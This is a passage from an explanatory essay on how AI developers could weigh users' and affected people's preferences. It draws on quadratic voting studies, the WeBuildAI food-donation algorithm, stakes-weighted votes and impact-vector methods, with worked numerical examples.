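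The paper doesn't make clear which survey answers this score came from. It can't be the rating in the table, because quadratic voting did better there with unequal tokens. The survey also had dozens of questions, so a few differences would probably look significant by chance. But a separate result fits the same pattern. Participants with equal tokens rated the process 0.81 points higher on political equality.

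One participant said the purpose was "to vote carefully for the option I care about most" and liked that the square root reduced other people's advantage in tokens. Another wanted ChatGPT to hold votes like this from time to time. Some Republicans and independents worried about complexity or outside influence, and some participants doubted that developers would act on the result. The experiment measured how people in groups of about 30 felt about a vote and did not change any deployed model.

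Sharma, Potter and colleagues also claim that quadratic voting gave marginalized people much more influence than one-person-one-vote would have. None of their groups used one-person-one-vote, so the experiment didn't test this.

### How unequal tokens become votes

For example, in a group of ten people with the 20/80 split, two hold 80 of the 100 tokens (40 each) and the other eight hold 2.5 each. Each person puts all their tokens on one option.

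| Method | Votes for each large holder | Votes for each small holder | The two large holders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Weighted voting | 40 | 2.5 | 80% |
| Quadratic voting | 6.3 | 1.6 | 50% |

With weighted voting, the two can outvote the other eight on anything. With quadratic voting, they can only tie, because having 16 times as many tokens gives each of them 4 times as many votes. That is still far more influence than they would have in a headcount, and a developer would have to justify it, because early adopters don't necessarily care more about a model's behavior than other people do, or have more to lose.

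Spreading tokens over several options increases a person's total votes. Someone with 40 tokens can cast 6.3 votes for one option or 3.2 for each of four, a total of 12.6. The increase makes sense when the questions are separate, because it encourages people to express a view on each. In the Inclusive.AI vote, the four options competed with one another, so how the researchers divided the list into options could have affected which one won.

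Suppose 10 people want more facts, 8 want more about emotions, and each has 100 tokens. Facts wins by 100 votes to 80. If the list had offered "more detail" and "more sources" instead of "more facts", and the 10 had split their tokens evenly between them, each of those options would get 71 votes and emotions would win. Georgescu and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy of an option doesn't change the winner, but they assume that nobody moves votes away from the original, which people who have already spent their budget would have to do to support the copy.

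### Evidence from surveys

Most of the evidence on quadratic voting comes from opinion surveys. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) surveyed US registered voters on ten policies, including background checks for gun buyers and a higher minimum wage. It randomly assigned people to a seven-point rating scale, to quadratic voting with 100 credits, or to the scale followed by quadratic voting. About 1,050 to 1,100 people in each group completed the survey.

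People spent 132 seconds on quadratic voting, compared with 102 on the scale, and changed their answers about five times instead of once. Among those who used both methods, 13.1% gave the strongest rating to at least eight of the ten policies, but only 7.2% cast strong votes (3 or more) on that many. Part of this difference comes from the budget, since 100 credits allow 4 votes on at most six policies. A shift away from extreme answers therefore doesn't prove that people's views are moderate.

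A better test is whether the votes predict what people do. Participants could ask for information on how to take action on each issue, and did so for about 42% of the policies to which they gave the strongest positive rating and about 43% of those on which they cast at least 3 positive votes. Within that second group, people who cast more votes on a policy were more likely to ask. The rating scale could not show this difference because it put all of a policy's strongest supporters in one category.

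Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) used a tougher test in *Who cares?*. They surveyed 3,551 US citizens and compared a rating scale, the same scale with an extra question about each issue's importance, and quadratic voting. Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to give to a group campaigning on gun control or immigration. In a second survey, some could write to the US Senate about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

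The ordinary scale predicted these actions reasonably well. Asking about importance improved the predictions somewhat, and quadratic voting improved them most consistently. On gun control, many people who would have chosen the top of the rating scale cast different numbers of votes under quadratic voting, and those who cast fewer tended to donate less.

This evidence is useful because it compares different people's answers on the same issue. In theory, credits show only each person's priorities, but here they also helped identify who would act. The donations may partly have measured priorities too, since respondents could give to only one group. Cavaillé and colleagues warn that two people who each spend 9 credits on a policy may not care about it equally.

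*I can show what I really like* (2021) argues that quadratic voting is more accurate than rating scales for learning what people would prioritize when resources are limited. It reports two online experiments, one on public opinion and one on people's preferences as users of a computer system. The result depended on giving participants enough voting credits.

None of these surveys decided anything, so respondents had little reason to vote strategically. Casella and Sanchez (2019) surveyed Californians about four proposals prepared for the 2016 ballot, then simulated 10,000 sets of elections from each of two samples to estimate what would happen in real referendums. They compared majority voting with quadratic voting and with storable votes, which people can save for an issue they care about. Both alternatives let minorities win more often and produced more benefit on average. Quadratic voting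 produced the higher average benefit, but it also more often let a minority win when the majority had more to lose.

### Colorado's budget votes

In spring 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to decide which new programs to fund. They could not afford them all and had to choose, for example, between addressing the opioid crisis and reducing the cost of health care (The Colorado Sun, 2019). RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* says that weeks of discussion had failed to settle the matter and that the vote gave party leaders a clear order of priorities. RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes quadratic voting, helped run the vote, so its account is not independent.

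The method remained in use for several years. By 2021, every Democratic lawmaker had 100 credits to divide among the bills waiting for funding, according to Colorado Politics' *Quadratic voting or how General Assembly Democrats decide what to fund* (2021). Quadratic voting suits this setting well because the lawmakers were a known group with one account each, they were voting on many separate bills, and most had reason to care about more than one.

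In January 2024, a Denver court ruled that the system was illegal, and Democrats replaced it, as Goodland reports in *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* calls the case a crucial lesson in transparency for public bodies. A company that polls its users doesn't have the same legal duties as a legislature, but its users would have a similar reason to ask how it counted their votes and what it did with the result.

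### Fake accounts and voting blocs

Quadratic voting gives people a strong reason to open extra accounts. Buying 100 votes from one account takes 10,000 credits, but 100 accounts can buy one vote each for a total of 100 credits. If each large holder in the ten-person example divided their 40 tokens among 16 accounts, their combined share of the votes would rise from 50% to 80%, the same share they would have without the square root.

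Fake accounts can distort a headcount as well as a quadratic vote. In either case, the developer can check that each account belongs to a different person, or can invite participants instead of letting anyone join. Inclusive.AI gave each user a digital wallet to verify their votes, but a wallet doesn't prove that its owner has no others. Checking identities would discourage some people from taking part, especially when the subject is as private as their conversations with a chatbot.

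Real people can get a similar advantage by cooperating. Suppose two friends have 100 credits each, and one cares only about a chatbot's tone while the other cares only about its privacy rules. If they vote separately, each casts 10 votes on their own question. If each spends 50 credits on both questions, together they cast 14.1 votes on each, or 41% more. A hundred people with a hundred different causes could cast ten times as many votes on each cause this way. An organized movement such as #keep4o could coordinate this far more easily than users who don't know one another.

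Secret ballots make such deals harder to enforce. Either friend could promise to help, then spend all 100 credits on their own question without the other knowing. Georgescu and colleagues also argue that some deals are unlikely because people won't tend to join a bloc that leaves them worse off than voting alone. Lalley and Weyl report that quadratic voting rarely loses much benefit in models that allow for collusion. But the election-law scholar Richard Hasen, whose objections *Quadratic Voting* summarizes, expects collusion to be one of the main reasons the method would fail in practice. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the count, so a developer may need to publish the totals and have an independent party verify the individual ballots.

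### Effort and unequal attention

Quadratic voting takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-up button, because voters have to learn the price rule, compare questions and keep track of their budget. This effort drove few people away in the survey by Quarfoot and colleagues, where 65% finished the quadratic voting version and 68% finished the rating scale. But Cavaillé and colleagues found that 6% dropped out with quadratic voting and 1% with the other methods. Those who left did not differ noticeably in their politics from those who stayed, though they may have differed in patience or comfort with numbers.

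Even people who enjoy voting may not think the extra precision is worth it. LessWrong, an online forum, had let members adjust their votes quadratically in its annual review of posts. *Do you want quadratic voting in the Final Voting Phase?*, a post about the 2020 review, leans toward keeping a simpler system with seven buttons because quadratic voting adds complexity. A developer can make the task easier by showing on screen how many credits each vote uses and how many remain, as the survey designers did, but voters still have to make the comparisons.

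People also differ in how closely they follow a subject. A user who reads every announcement about a chatbot will know which proposals are close and can put their credits where they are most likely to matter. Someone with little interest may not vote at all. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a nearly indifferent voter who knows that someone else has a very strong preference, and abstains because changing the result would take too many credits. This does little harm if the person really is indifferent, but when many people each have a small amount to lose, their absence can let a minority win when it shouldn't.

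Inviting a random sample, paying its members to take part and giving them time for discussion before the vote would each make attention more equal. Inclusive.AI paid its participants and gave them time for discussion. Discussion might even help some people realize that a model's behavior affects them, if another participant describes having the same problem. But they could spend credits on that behavior only if the developer had put it on the ballot.

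## Giving more say to those most affected: a food-donation algorithm

Quadratic voting gives too little influence to people who underestimate how much a decision affects them, whereas stakes weighting doesn't rely on their estimates. A food charity in Pittsburgh helped researchers design a system of unequal votes that came close to stakes weighting, although the people with the most votes were not those with the most to lose.

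*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the project. When a grocery store or other donor has surplus food, the charity, 412 Food Rescue, picks a shelter, food pantry or other organization to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations.

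The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce this work and spread the food more evenly, but its stakeholders had different interests. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers driving time, but it favors organizations in wealthier areas, where donors are often located. Sending it where people need it most can mean longer drives.

### Models that vote on people's behalf

The researchers worked for a year with the three employees who oversaw the matching, and with eight people from recipient organizations, six donors and six volunteers. (One of the "volunteers" was a couple who built a model together.) They used factors that stakeholders had mentioned in earlier interviews:

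- travel time
- the recipient organization's size
- poverty, income and access to fresh food in its clients' neighborhood
- the time since its last donation
- the number of donations it had received in the past three months
- the type of food

They left out addresses and types of organization, which might have led participants to guess at clients' race, gender or age.

Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two randomly generated recipients should get a donation. A program then estimated how much weight that person gave each factor and scored recipients by the weighted sum of their factors. This is much like fitting a reward model, except that each person gets a separate model fitted only to their own answers.

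Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, assigning points to each factor. Each then compared their rule with the model learned from their answers, without knowing which was which. Lee and colleagues report that ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

The two methods could produce different results for the same person. One employee's learned model emphasized travel time, because the questions reminded her of daily operations, while her written rule favored poorer neighborhoods. She chose the learned model because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. A shelter director chose his written rule because he thought a policy should follow from principles, even though the rule predicted only 76% of his choices on new questions and the learned model predicted 90%.

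For each donation, every model ranks all the organizations that could take it. A Borda count then combines the rankings. If there are m organizations, each gets m − 1 points from every model that ranks it first, m − 2 from every model that ranks it second, and so on down to zero for last place. A dispatcher sees the twelve organizations with the most points and makes the final choice.

### How participants divided the votes

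All but one participant thought a group's share of the vote should depend on its role. The researchers used the average of the shares participants suggested and split each group's votes evenly among its members.

| Group | Models | Share if each model counted equally | Share chosen | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
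| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

Thirteen of 15 participants gave the staff the largest share, because the staff run the operation and know the most about it. Fourteen, including the donors, put the donors last or tied for last, because donors aren't involved after they hand over the food. Participants valued the recipients' opinions because the system depends on organizations accepting the food, and they valued the volunteers' opinions because volunteers deal with both donors and recipients.

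These weights can change who gets a donation. Suppose the staff rank three recipients in the order X, Y, Z, the recipient organizations and donors rank them Z, Y, X, and the volunteers rank them Y, Z, X. If each model counts equally, Z wins with 34 points, against 29 for Y and 6 for X. With the chosen weights, Y wins with 119, against 92 for X and 89 for Z. Counting each model equally wouldn't have been neutral either, because the researchers had decided how many people to recruit from each group.

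The participants mainly rewarded knowledge and responsibility rather than stakes. A shelter that misses a delivery has more to lose than the employee who arranges it, but the employee's model had five times as many votes. The people who eat the food probably had the most at stake, but they had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about the delivery process and that the charity didn't have their contact details. Staff at the recipient organizations were supposed to represent them, but those organizations had a smaller share of the vote than they would have had with equal votes. The charity's staff also had more influence than their 46% share, because one of them made the final choice.

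### What changed in the allocations

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations from five months of 2018 and compared the results with what dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organization | 59 | 20 |
| Share received by the half of organizations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
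| Inequality on the Gini scale (0 is equal, 100 is one organization getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The food went to more organizations and to poorer areas without longer drives. Picking recipients at random would have spread donations still more evenly, with a Gini score of 32, but would not have favored poorer areas.

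The simulation included only some of the constraints dispatchers had faced, such as opening hours, so the real improvement could be smaller. Lee and colleagues report no results for the same models with equal votes, so we can't tell whether the unequal votes helped. The unequal votes may have made little difference, because the groups' average models all favored needier recipients and all ranked distance among their top three factors. The main difference was that staff gave much more weight to travel time and the date of the last donation. A volunteer who cared most about poverty, income and food access trusted the charity less after seeing this.

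The models also showed that some volunteers gave need just as much weight as short drives. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, because that was the impression vocal volunteers gave. One employee concluded that "you end up hearing from the people who care". The charity discovered its mistake because it had asked volunteers who weren't complaining.

### The case for weighting by stakes

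Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle explains why we normally let the residents of a town or country decide things together, since what they do affects one another's interests. The principle would give a say to the charity's clients and to the people in Grok's images, although neither group uses the software.

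This principle determines who gets a vote but not how large each vote should be. If everyone affected had one vote, a family that might miss dinner would count the same as a driver who might arrive home ten minutes late. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would instead make power proportional to stakes. They treat equal votes as the special case where stakes are roughly equal, which they think we can reasonably assume in major political elections. Their approach also avoids a sharp line between people who are affected and people who aren't, because someone with a tiny stake gets a tiny vote.

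One reason to accept this is their theorem that votes weighted by stakes choose the option with the larger total benefit. Another is personal autonomy. If people should control their own lives, they should have more control over decisions that shape more of their lives. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue from autonomy that a person's weight in each decision should depend only on how much that decision affects them. They reject a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give people equal total voting power across all the decisions they take part in. Under that proposal, as with an equal budget of credits, someone deeply affected by many decisions would have to spread their influence thinly.

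Stakeholder theory, which comes from business management, gives a different reason to listen. R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) advised managers to deal with people who can affect an organization as well as people it affects. Volunteers have power over the charity because deliveries stop if they stop driving. The charity also affects its clients, but they have little power over it.

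### Groups with an urgent claim and nothing else

Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood turned stakeholder theory into a test in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997). They ask whether managers think a group has each of three attributes:

- Power means that the group can make the organization do something it otherwise wouldn't.
- Legitimacy means that people generally accept the group's claim as proper.
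- Urgency means that the claim can't wait and is very important to the group.

A group can have power, legitimacy and urgency, and the more of these it has, the more attention managers will pay to it. A group that has only urgency is a "demanding" stakeholder, which Mitchell, Agle and Wood compare to a mosquito buzzing in a manager's ear. Their example is a lone protester outside a chemical company's headquarters who says the company is causing the end of the world. Managers may find the protester irritating, but they needn't do much in response.

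A group with urgency and legitimacy but no power is "dependent" because it needs someone else to take up its cause. The charity's clients fit this description, and so did the people in Grok's images until regulators and the public intervened.

The test reasonably predicts whom managers will listen to, but it is a poor guide to whom they should listen to. It counts power as much as legitimacy, so a group that gains power gets more attention even if it has no more at stake. It also depends on what managers already believe. Suppose the first ten families to report that a chatbot is feeding a relative's delusions have only their own accounts as evidence. The company may see them as no different from the protester. A developer who weights by stakes would investigate whether the harm was real and, if it was, give the families' claim more weight even if they still had no power.

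Urgency is closer to intensity than to stakes, because it includes how important the claim is to the people making it. A vocal group can therefore pass this part of the test when little is at stake, and people who don't realize that something is harming them can fail it.

### Objections to unequal weights

Whoever measures the stakes gains power over the result. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) argues that doctors should have more votes than ethicists on an AI system that looks for cancer in medical images, but warns that choosing weights is subjective. Its example also mixes two reasons for extra weight. A doctor knows more about which errors the system will make, while a patient has more to lose from them. A developer could ask the doctor what will happen and the patient which outcome is worse, without combining knowledge and stakes in one number.

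Another way to limit the measurer's power is to set weights for kinds of harm before anyone knows who will claim them. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for dividing a shared budget, participants set weights for different kinds of impact. Each value then gets its own share of a virtual budget and a receipt showing how the money was spent. A similar rule for a chatbot might give a week of lost sleep the same weight no matter who loses it. People could still disagree about the weight, but it would be harder for them to choose one that favors their friends.

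It is also easy to claim to be affected, so if saying "this harms me" brought 30 votes, people with nothing at stake would say it too. The food algorithm partly avoids this problem because a neighborhood's poverty rate comes from the census and the date of the last donation comes from the charity's records. A chatbot developer could likewise look for evidence from clinicians, follow-up surveys or incident reports. Demanding proof from each person would exclude those who can't provide it, so it may be better to check a random sample of claims and set one weight for the whole group.

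A harder problem is that who is affected depends on what is decided. People in the next county have nothing at stake if the charity chooses only among ways to share food within Pittsburgh, but a great deal if it considers expanding there. Whoever writes the list of options therefore decides whose interests count. Goodin pointed out this circularity and concluded that the principle should cover everyone who might be affected by any decision that could be on the agenda, which could mean nearly everyone in the world.

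Proportional weights make that conclusion more manageable. Someone with a 1% chance of losing 30 units has an expected stake of 0.3, so they can be included without getting a full vote. But a weighted vote doesn't help people if the option they want isn't on the ballot. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes a similar criticism of San Francisco's system for assigning students to schools. It argues that collecting preferences can be useful when stakeholders have fairly equal power and resources, but that in San Francisco it created "only a facade of democracy". People also need a way to propose options and challenge the rules.

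Finally, unequal votes may be incompatible with treating people as equals. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny: "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say". But the paper argues that people can still relate as equals when those with more at stake get a larger vote. The weights needn't imply that anyone is superior, since the same rule applies to everyone and a person with a large vote on one question may have a small vote on the next. This defense is much weaker for the food algorithm, where the staff have the largest share of the vote on every donation.

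### An impact vector and a limit on harm

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how a developer could calculate what a model does to each person. As in several methods described earlier, they represent a person's preferences as a list of weights on features of an outcome. They then summarize the model's choices as another list, its impact vector:

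Impact = average of (features of option 1 − features of option 2) × (chance of choosing option 1 − ½)

The average covers all the questions the model will face, and subtracting ½ compares the model with a coin flip. A person's benefit from the model is the sum, over all features, of each feature's impact times the weight that person gives it.

Suppose the food algorithm faces two equally common questions. In the first, the needier recipient is 4 points higher on need and 2 points lower on nearness. In the second, the needier recipient is 1 point higher on need and 3 points lower on nearness. If the model always picks the needier recipient in the first case and the nearer one in the second, its impact is 0.75 on need and 0.25 on nearness. Someone who gives need a weight of 2 and nearness a weight of 1 gets a benefit of 1.75, while someone with weights of 1 and 3 gets 1.5.

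The developer can then multiply each person's benefit by a weight of its choice, add up the results and look for the impact vector with the highest total. It can also require a minimum benefit for every person or group. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between a needier recipient and a nearer one. Nine people prefer the needier recipient by 1 unit each, and a tenth person prefers the nearer one by 4 units.

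| Largest loss allowed | How often the model picks the needier recipient | The tenth person's benefit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | −2 | 2.5 |
| 1 unit | 75% | −1 | 1.25 |
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a limit works like giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here, the tenth person's weight rises from 1 to 2.25, where their preference balances those of the other nine (2.25 × 4 = 9). A fixed limit and a larger weight are therefore closely related, although they looked like alternatives in OpenAI's statements about sycophancy. With a limit, the developer decides how much harm is acceptable, and that determines the weight for a given population and set of options. If either changes, the developer has to recalculate the weight.

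The minimum is measured against a coin flip, so if both of a chatbot's possible answers would harm someone, choosing the less harmful one counts as a benefit. A developer concerned about serious harm would also need to compare the model's answer with giving no answer, or with how the person would fare without the product.

### Making lies pointless

If everyone reports how strong their preferences are, standard training rewards exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that anyone with any influence gains by multiplying all their reported preferences by a number above 1, and gains more the larger the number.

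The remedy is to keep only the direction of each preference. The developer works out which option each person would choose on every question, and can combine these votes with any rule under which an extra vote for an option never hurts it and a unanimous vote decides the question. Nobody can then gain by lying, for the same reason as in a simple vote between two options.

One such rule is a lottery in which the developer draws a person at random for each question and gives the answer that person would choose. A single model can at least closely approximate the lottery's average effect on everyone, so the developer doesn't have to run a separate model for each person. Standard training already has the same average effect as drawing a rater at random and copying their choice, if the training questions match those the model gets in use. The odds of being drawn then depend on who supplied the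 labels.

Ignoring intensity can lead to a much worse outcome. If the tenth person in the example would lose 20 units instead of 4, the vote would still be nine to one for the needier recipient, although the nearer one would be much better in total. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly the lottery can do in such cases, whatever odds the developer sets in advance.

Weighting votes by stakes can restore some of the missing information. If outside evidence shows that the tenth person has 20 times as much at stake, the developer can give that person 20 votes, and they will win 20 to 9. The result about lying still holds, because a weighted majority vote is one of the permitted rules. But the weights must not depend on what people report. If anyone could get 20 votes by claiming a large stake, people would lie about their stakes instead of their preferences.

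### Results for food donations and chatbot answers

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these methods on four sets of real choices. The food data came from 19 of the charity's stakeholders, who each answered 45 questions. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people in Community Alignment, a public dataset of comparisons collected in five countries. The table shows how much less benefit a lottery with equal odds would produce than the best possible model.

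| Choices | Average size of the majority | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 83% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 76% | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 71% | 41.8% |

The paper calls the losses limited, and they are far from the worst case, but almost a third of the possible benefit is a lot to give up for honest answers. The food result also shows that people with the same values can disagree about decisions. Most stakeholders wanted both short drives and deliveries to needy areas, but they split on many questions because they differed on how many extra miles the needier recipient was worth.

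On the chatbot data, standard training, the lottery and the model with the highest total benefit all left some people worse off than a coin flip would have. Setting a minimum benefit protected these people but lowered the average benefit, which fell further as the minimum rose. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences.

"Harm" here means that the model tends to choose answers a person wouldn't have chosen. The study had no information about anyone's health, money or safety. The researchers estimated the strength of people's preferences from how consistently they chose, which is a poor guide to what they have at stake. The estimates for individuals are also rough. Each person's fitted preferences predicted about 80% of their other choices on food and 75% on chatbot answers. When the researchers split each person's answers in half and used each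 half to estimate how people's participation affected others, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.46 for food and 0.39 for chatbots. These estimates are too uncertain to use for deciding which individual users deserve extra protection.

### What a chatbot with a billion users would need

The charity had 23 models to combine and about eight factors to consider. The developer of a chatbot with a billion users would first have to list the ways its answers affect people. Wojtowicz and colleagues used 15 features for chatbot answers and don't claim these are enough. A list based on which answers people prefer could leave out the effects that matter most, such as dependence that builds up over months. The developer would have to follow people over time to find those effects.

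The developer would also need to know which questions people will ask, because the impact vector is an average over them. The questions change whenever users find a new use for the chatbot, so it would have to keep recalculating the vector from current conversations.

Asking everyone isn't practical. If a billion people each answered 45 questions at 10 seconds per question, they would spend 125 million hours in total. A random sample is enough to estimate average preferences, but it may contain almost nobody from a small group at high risk. The developer should therefore recruit more people from such groups and then correct for their overrepresentation.

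Suppose a developer has 1 billion users, 1 in 1,000 of whom is at high risk, and recruits 1,000 high-risk users and 9,000 others. Each high-risk participant then represents 1,000 users, and each of the others represents 111,000. Counting all participants equally would accidentally give high-risk users 111 times their normal weight relative to the others. If evidence showed that high-risk users had 20 times as much at stake, the right weights would be 20,000 for each high-risk participant and 111,000 for each of the others.

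Limits on harm would have to apply to groups or to specific kinds of harm. If two users have exactly opposite preferences about a shared behavior, one can do better than a coin flip only if the other does worse. A billion people will include many such pairs, so a rule that nobody may do worse than a coin flip would leave the developer choosing at random. A rule against encouraging delusions avoids this problem because it doesn't protect every preference.

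Privacy is another reason not to give each user a personal weight. A company would have to know who is ill, poor or isolated, and could misuse that information. It could instead attach the weight to a situation, for example by giving clinicians' judgments more influence over how the chatbot responds to signs of a crisis. The rule would then cover anyone who showed those signs, without the company keeping a permanent record of who they were.

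People who don't use the chatbot need representatives, as the charity's clients did. The developer should check that these representatives know what the people they represent want, and should weight their votes by those people's stakes. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that models contributed by different people could vote by Borda count, as in the food project, and that developers could weight decisions by how much each model contributes. Weighting by contribution would give more say to people with data and skills to offer, and leave out people who are affected but have nothing to contribute.

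The developer would also have to publish the weights, explain the evidence for them and let people challenge them. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people grow tired of repeated consultations that don't lead to visible results. The food charity's software showed dispatchers how each group had ranked every recommended recipient. A chatbot company could similarly report, after each revision, what each affected group wanted, how much weight it received and whether it got its way.
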